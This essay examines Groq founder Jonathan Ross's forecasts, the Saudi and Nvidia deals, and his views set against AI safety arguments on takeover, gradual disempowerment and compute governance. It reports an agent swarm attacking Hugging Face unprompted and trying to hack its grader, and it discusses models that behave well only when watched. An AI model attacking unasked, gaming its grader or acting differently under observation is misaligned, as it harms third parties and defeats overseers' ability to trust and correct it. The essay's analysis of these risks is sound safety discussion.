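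Groq never came close to that position. In spring 2024 Ross told Palihapitiya that the company would deploy 100,000 LPUs by the end of the year and 1.5 million by the end of 2025. He said that would probably be half of the world's inference compute, and more than all the big cloud companies had combined for generative AI. Signed deals covered a little over 10 per cent of the goal, but he expected the rest to be easier because the first deals are the hardest.

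The largest known installation, Groq's data centre in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, was much smaller, with 19,000 LPUs when it opened in December 2024, according to eeNews Europe (2025). A total for the end of 2025 is hard to find, but Groq's electricity plans allow a rough check. In June 2026 Groq said it expected to scale towards 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. Even that much power, divided among 1.5 million chips, would be 133 watts each, including cooling and networking, which is low for AI chips in a data centre. Groq almost certainly missed the forecast by a wide margin.

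Counting chips is a poor way to estimate a share of the world's compute, and even 1.5 million LPUs would have been less compute than it sounds. Ross compared the number with the 500,000 H100 GPUs that he said Nvidia had deployed in 2023, but an LPU holds only a small piece of a model. If one copy of a model needs 500 LPUs, 1.5 million of them can run 3,000 copies, though each copy would be fast and could serve many people.

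Groq has done better at giving people access. It had 75,000 developers when Ross made the forecast, over a million in 2025, and more than six million by August 2026, according to Groq. These numbers are the best evidence that the company served its mission, though they don't show how much compute each developer gets.

### The Saudi deal

In February 2025 Groq announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia, more than twice what it had raised from investors the previous August. The money was to expand the Dammam data centre, which Groq had set up with the technology arm of the state oil company Aramco. According to Reuters' *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025), the centre would support Allam, a language model, among other things.

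Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and Ross had named dictatorships as the threat to human agency a little over a year earlier. When el Kaliouby asked what the Saudis were doing with the chips, Ross said the use was "mostly commercial" and that the centre served customers worldwide. Groq told Reuters that it had the American export licences it needed.

This is a reasonable defence against the suspicion that Groq was equipping a surveillance state, although "mostly" leaves some of the use unexplained. It does little to address influence, because a government that pays for a company's expansion and has the data centre on its soil can ask for favours or threaten to shut the data centre down. An export licence shows that Washington allowed the shipment, not that the deal protects anyone's agency. Hosting Allam also raises the question Ross asked about DeepSeek, because Groq's chips will run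 a model whatever its political slant.

A better argument for the deal is that compute should not belong only to Americans and Chinese. If Groq had refused every undemocratic government, many people would have had to wait longer for fast AI nearby. But the data centre that spreads compute to another part of the world also puts more of it within an authoritarian government's reach. Ross's worry about concentration supports the deal but his worry about dictatorships counts against it, and he has not said which should take priority.

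### The Nvidia licence

Groq announced the non-exclusive licence on 24 December 2025. Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, were to join Nvidia, and a new chief executive would run what remained of the company. Most reports put the price at $20 billion, though Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

Ross told Senra that Groq had found a way to make GPUs and LPUs work together and asked to buy about 100,000 GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought it might be better to offer the combination to all of Nvidia's customers. The money arrived about three weeks after the call in which the idea first came up. Ross's account fits what he had said before the deal, when he told el Kaliouby that he did not really see Groq as a challenger to Nvidia and advised customers to get every GPU they could.

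US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) disagree. In a March letter to Huang, they wrote that Nvidia has roughly 90 per cent of the market for high-end data centre GPUs and had acquired Groq "in all but name". Another company can in theory still license Groq's technology, but the senators argue that the licence is worth much less now that the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. They also cite a report that the deal ended talks about OpenAI using Groq's chips. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

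Soon after the announcement, the Justice Department opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid an antitrust review. Companies have to report a large merger in advance, and the government can try to block it, but a licence and some new hires look like ordinary business. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the case may be hard to prove, because antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands. Warren and Blumenthal point to a federal rule that requires regulators to look at the substance of a deal if its purpose was to avoid the law. Nvidia could face a fine, but the department is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

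Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story an example of "the American system working as designed". Nvidia can also point out that the licence is non-exclusive and that Groq still exists. Ross was right that the technology would reach other customers. By August 2026 Nvidia had its Groq 3 LPX system in full production, and it named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it. Nvidia can probably put LPUs in more data centres than Groq could have alone.

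Wider distribution serves Ross's aim of giving everyone access, but it does not give customers more suppliers. Groq now equips its data centres with Nvidia systems based on technology that Groq invented. When the two companies sold rival chips, Groq had to be cheaper or faster to win a customer. Nvidia has less reason to cut the price of an LPU, since many potential buyers would otherwise buy its GPUs.

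## Where safety-focused critics agree and disagree with Ross

No safety researcher seems to have criticized Ross by name, and he has not replied to any of them. This section therefore compares views stated separately, often about somewhat different questions.

### Could AI take control against our will?

The best-known argument that it could comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares also explained it in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). In outline:

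1. Companies are trying to build AI that is much smarter than people, and will probably succeed if nobody stops them.
2. Developers grow these systems more than they design them. They write the training procedure but do not understand what comes out of it.
3. Training rewards good behaviour, which many different drives can produce. A model may end up wanting something slightly different from what its developers intended.
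4. The difference hardly matters while the model is weak. It grows once the model can pursue its aims in ways that never came up in training.
5. A system much smarter than people would win a conflict with them. It would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

Soares compares training to evolution. Early humans' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well because such food was scarce, but the same taste later led their descendants to invent Oreos. Someone watching the early humans would have had little reason to expect this. Soares thinks a chatbot's helpfulness is similarly weak evidence that training worked, because a chatbot with odd drives would also be helpful if those drives happened to coincide with what its developers want.

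He therefore looks at cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Some chatbots have encouraged users who were becoming psychotic, although the same models, when asked, answer that such a person should get some sleep. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between judgement and behaviour in AISI's replay of its cybersecurity test.

Ross accepts part of this argument. His telescope analogy assumes that intelligence can far exceed ours. He suspects that guardrails get easier as models get smarter, which contradicts the claim that small flaws grow with capability. But his evidence is that smarter models behave with more nuance, and Soares would expect that too. Ross has given no known answer on whether developers can choose a model's drives, or on what a much smarter system would do if its aims conflicted with ours. He worries that people will hand over their decisions to AI, which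 assumes that AI won't take over those decisions first.

His AlphaGo lesson also creates a problem for him. If extra compute makes a fixed model better, a model that was too weak to do damage in its developer's tests may become dangerous on far more hardware.

Some researchers reject the argument outright. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). The strongest reply is probably Quintin Pope's, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that evolution shaped our genes but could not correct behaviour such as overeating as it happened, whereas AI developers can train a model on the behaviour itself and retrain it when a new temptation appears. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora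 Belrose and Pope also dispute the inference that a model probably has a bad drive because many drives would fit its training. Far more possible neural networks would memorize their training data than learn the general pattern, yet trained networks usually learn the pattern.

This reply greatly weakens the certainty in the book's title, but it weakens the underlying worry less. Developers can correct only the behaviour they notice, and they would see nothing to correct in a model that behaves well whenever they are watching.

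Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes the danger seriously but does not treat disaster as nearly certain. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argued that the danger comes from building systems that pursue goals, and that researchers should instead work on AI that explains and predicts without acting. Such AI could not do much of what Ross uses AI for. In October 2026, Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies.

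Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful but wants to slow down. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still believes good choices can make the risks "very small" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

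### Could people give control away?

Ross's worry about delegation has a much closer match in the safety literature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI rebelling. It starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need people.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, which steers production towards human needs. If AI does the work, people will earn a smaller share of income and have less say in what gets made.

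Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for its policing and paperwork has less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil-rich states that barely tax their people already have a similar problem.

Culture depends on people too. An idea used to spread only if people passed it on, which somewhat limited how harmful it could be to them. AI systems that write, recommend and keep people company can spread ideas with much less human involvement.

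These changes also reinforce each other. Voters can normally ask the government to correct a market that treats them badly. But if AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI systems produce most of the political commentary, voters have less influence over the government just when they need its help.

Ross advises people to delegate simple decisions and keep the important ones. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that individual choice is enough, because competition can override it. Suppose a bank follows Ross's advice and has a loan officer consider every mortgage, while a rival lets AI decide in seconds and charges less, which cheap, fast inference like Groq's would make easier. The first bank loses its customers and either copies the rival or closes. AI then makes the loan officer's decisions, though she never chose to hand them over and her customers only chose a cheaper mortgage.

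They also treat the outcome as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People without economic or political leverage may be unable to regain it, and could eventually lose access to what they need to live. Ross talks about people losing their purpose and the habit of making decisions, which sounds much less final.

Ross predicts labour shortages, and if employers still need people, the economic part of the process stalls. But he also expects a time when people don't have to work, and compares them to the children of rich parents. Someone who lives on payments from a state that no longer needs her is in a weaker position than an heir, who has a legal claim to her trust fund and courts to enforce it.

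There are reasons to doubt that people would lose all their influence. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet democracies treat them fairly well, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. People could also use AI to notice that they are losing influence and to organize against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a good case that the danger exists, but it cannot show how strong these defences would be.

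The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a related loss. In remarks quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he says that in 5 to 20 years nobody may understand finance, politics or science any more. Cheap access to AI would help if the AI could explain these subjects well, but people would then have to trust its explanations.

### Should compute be abundant or governed?

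Ross wants compute to be so cheap that everyone can use it. Many safety researchers want governments to regulate AI development by controlling chips and data centres, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. A government can count chips and withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The supply chain is also very narrow. A few companies design the best chips, fewer can manufacture them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

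Regulators could use this to see who is building powerful AI and to enforce limits. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommended exempting small-scale computing, which would leave the people Ross compares to hotel guests charging their phones largely unaffected.

Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on training compute miss whatever ability a model gains from extra compute during inference, when it is running. AI companies also run models to do research on the next ones. A regulator therefore cannot ignore a data centre just because it does only inference.

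Newer proposals concern how companies use their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that companies report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that auditors check the reports. His colleagues Larsen and Dean, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would then cap the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

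Ross might like this plan, because customers would get 2.7 times as much of the company's compute and the restriction would fall on the few companies with the most. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent a takeover. The plan also depends on auditors knowing where the compute is. If compute were plentiful everywhere, as Ross wants, a company could more easily do forbidden research on chips nobody was checking.

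Customers may also have to give up some compute. The economist Li Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a company that can take compute for safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable models. Taking it from that work delays better products, so if those products are valuable enough, the company loses less by taking it from customers. In Gan's baseline case, taking compute from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the trade-off is real, and Ross has not discussed it. Making more chips would ease the trade-off, but would also give companies more compute for building stronger models.

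Amodei's November 2026 plan relies less on limiting compute at home. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants from legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block their release or internal use.
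- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before its developer used it to improve the next one.
- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He and his colleagues want a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement, because they think making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

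Amodei's plan deals with chips mainly in relation to China. He wants strong export controls and a ban on Chinese remote access to data centres. Ross told Masters of Scale that inference is "a global game" and that Groq could answer a query from halfway around the world faster than anyone else. A ban on remote access would limit that kind of service. Ross might still accept it, given how much he distrusts the Chinese Communist Party, but "everyone gets access" would then need an exception for people living under its rule.

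Restrictions can also concentrate power. Somebody has to decide who may buy chips or release a model, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's own company is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei in effect replies that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws. This only partly answers Karpf, because a government that can block models also has a lot of power and may use it badly.

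The objection is strongest against export controls and costly licences. It is weaker against a cap on research at the biggest companies, because that would limit the companies that already have the most compute. Such a cap could help ordinary customers, for whom Ross's case for abundance is strongest.

### Who should make the important decisions?

In late November 2026, a dispute broke out over the question Ross had raised the year before. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that once AI makes better decisions than people, more people will die if humans insist on keeping control.

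Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to let AI decide in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, also without naming it, called for people to have agency over the future.

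Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly fit his distinction, though, since AI can make a life-and-death decision without governing society.

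Ross would leave important decisions to people, while Amodei distinguishes between AI doing a job and AI ruling people. A car's emergency braking is extremely important to the people inside, so a literal reading of Ross's rule would leave it to the driver. He probably doesn't mean that, but he has not explained what makes a decision important. Ross would want people to choose their own careers, whereas Amodei's distinction does not clearly forbid letting AI choose for them.

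Amodei's distinction is harder to apply when tasks add up. Suppose a government has AI decide every disability claim from start to finish. Each decision is a task, and elected politicians still write the rules. But the rules never cover every case, so over a few years the AI's judgements would become the policy. An appeal to a human official would help if the official had time to do more than approve the AI's decision.

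Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The criticism fits Groq fairly well, though he was not talking about Ross. Groq gave people free access, but its chips run just as fast for someone handing over an important decision as for someone thinking it through. Anthropic, which had gone public the week before, has its own commercial reasons to defend automation.

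### Jensen Huang and the "0% chance"

Ross's chief executive at Nvidia, Jensen Huang, rejects talk of doom far more bluntly. In a September interview with CBS, he said of the year 2030, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). That remark covers only the next few years, though many people took it as a verdict on AI doom in general. In July he made a broader claim, calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

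Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that if AI companies cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and he supports outside auditors, as Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'*. He sees safety as an engineering and testing problem, and expects the compute used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold. Nvidia would sell much of that compute, and would lose sales if governments slowed AI down.

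Ross also suspects AI companies of using fear to escape existing laws. This suspicion is partly fair, because Amodei's plan to coordinate the pace of development needs government support to get around legal obstacles. But it is wrong about Amodei on liability, since he wrote in November that new rules should not weaken companies' responsibility for the harm they cause.

In 2025, before he joined Nvidia, Ross said only that he was "less worried" about AI taking over than about people losing their purpose and agency. Someone who thought a takeover had a one in ten chance could say the same, so it would be wrong to attribute Huang's views to Ross.
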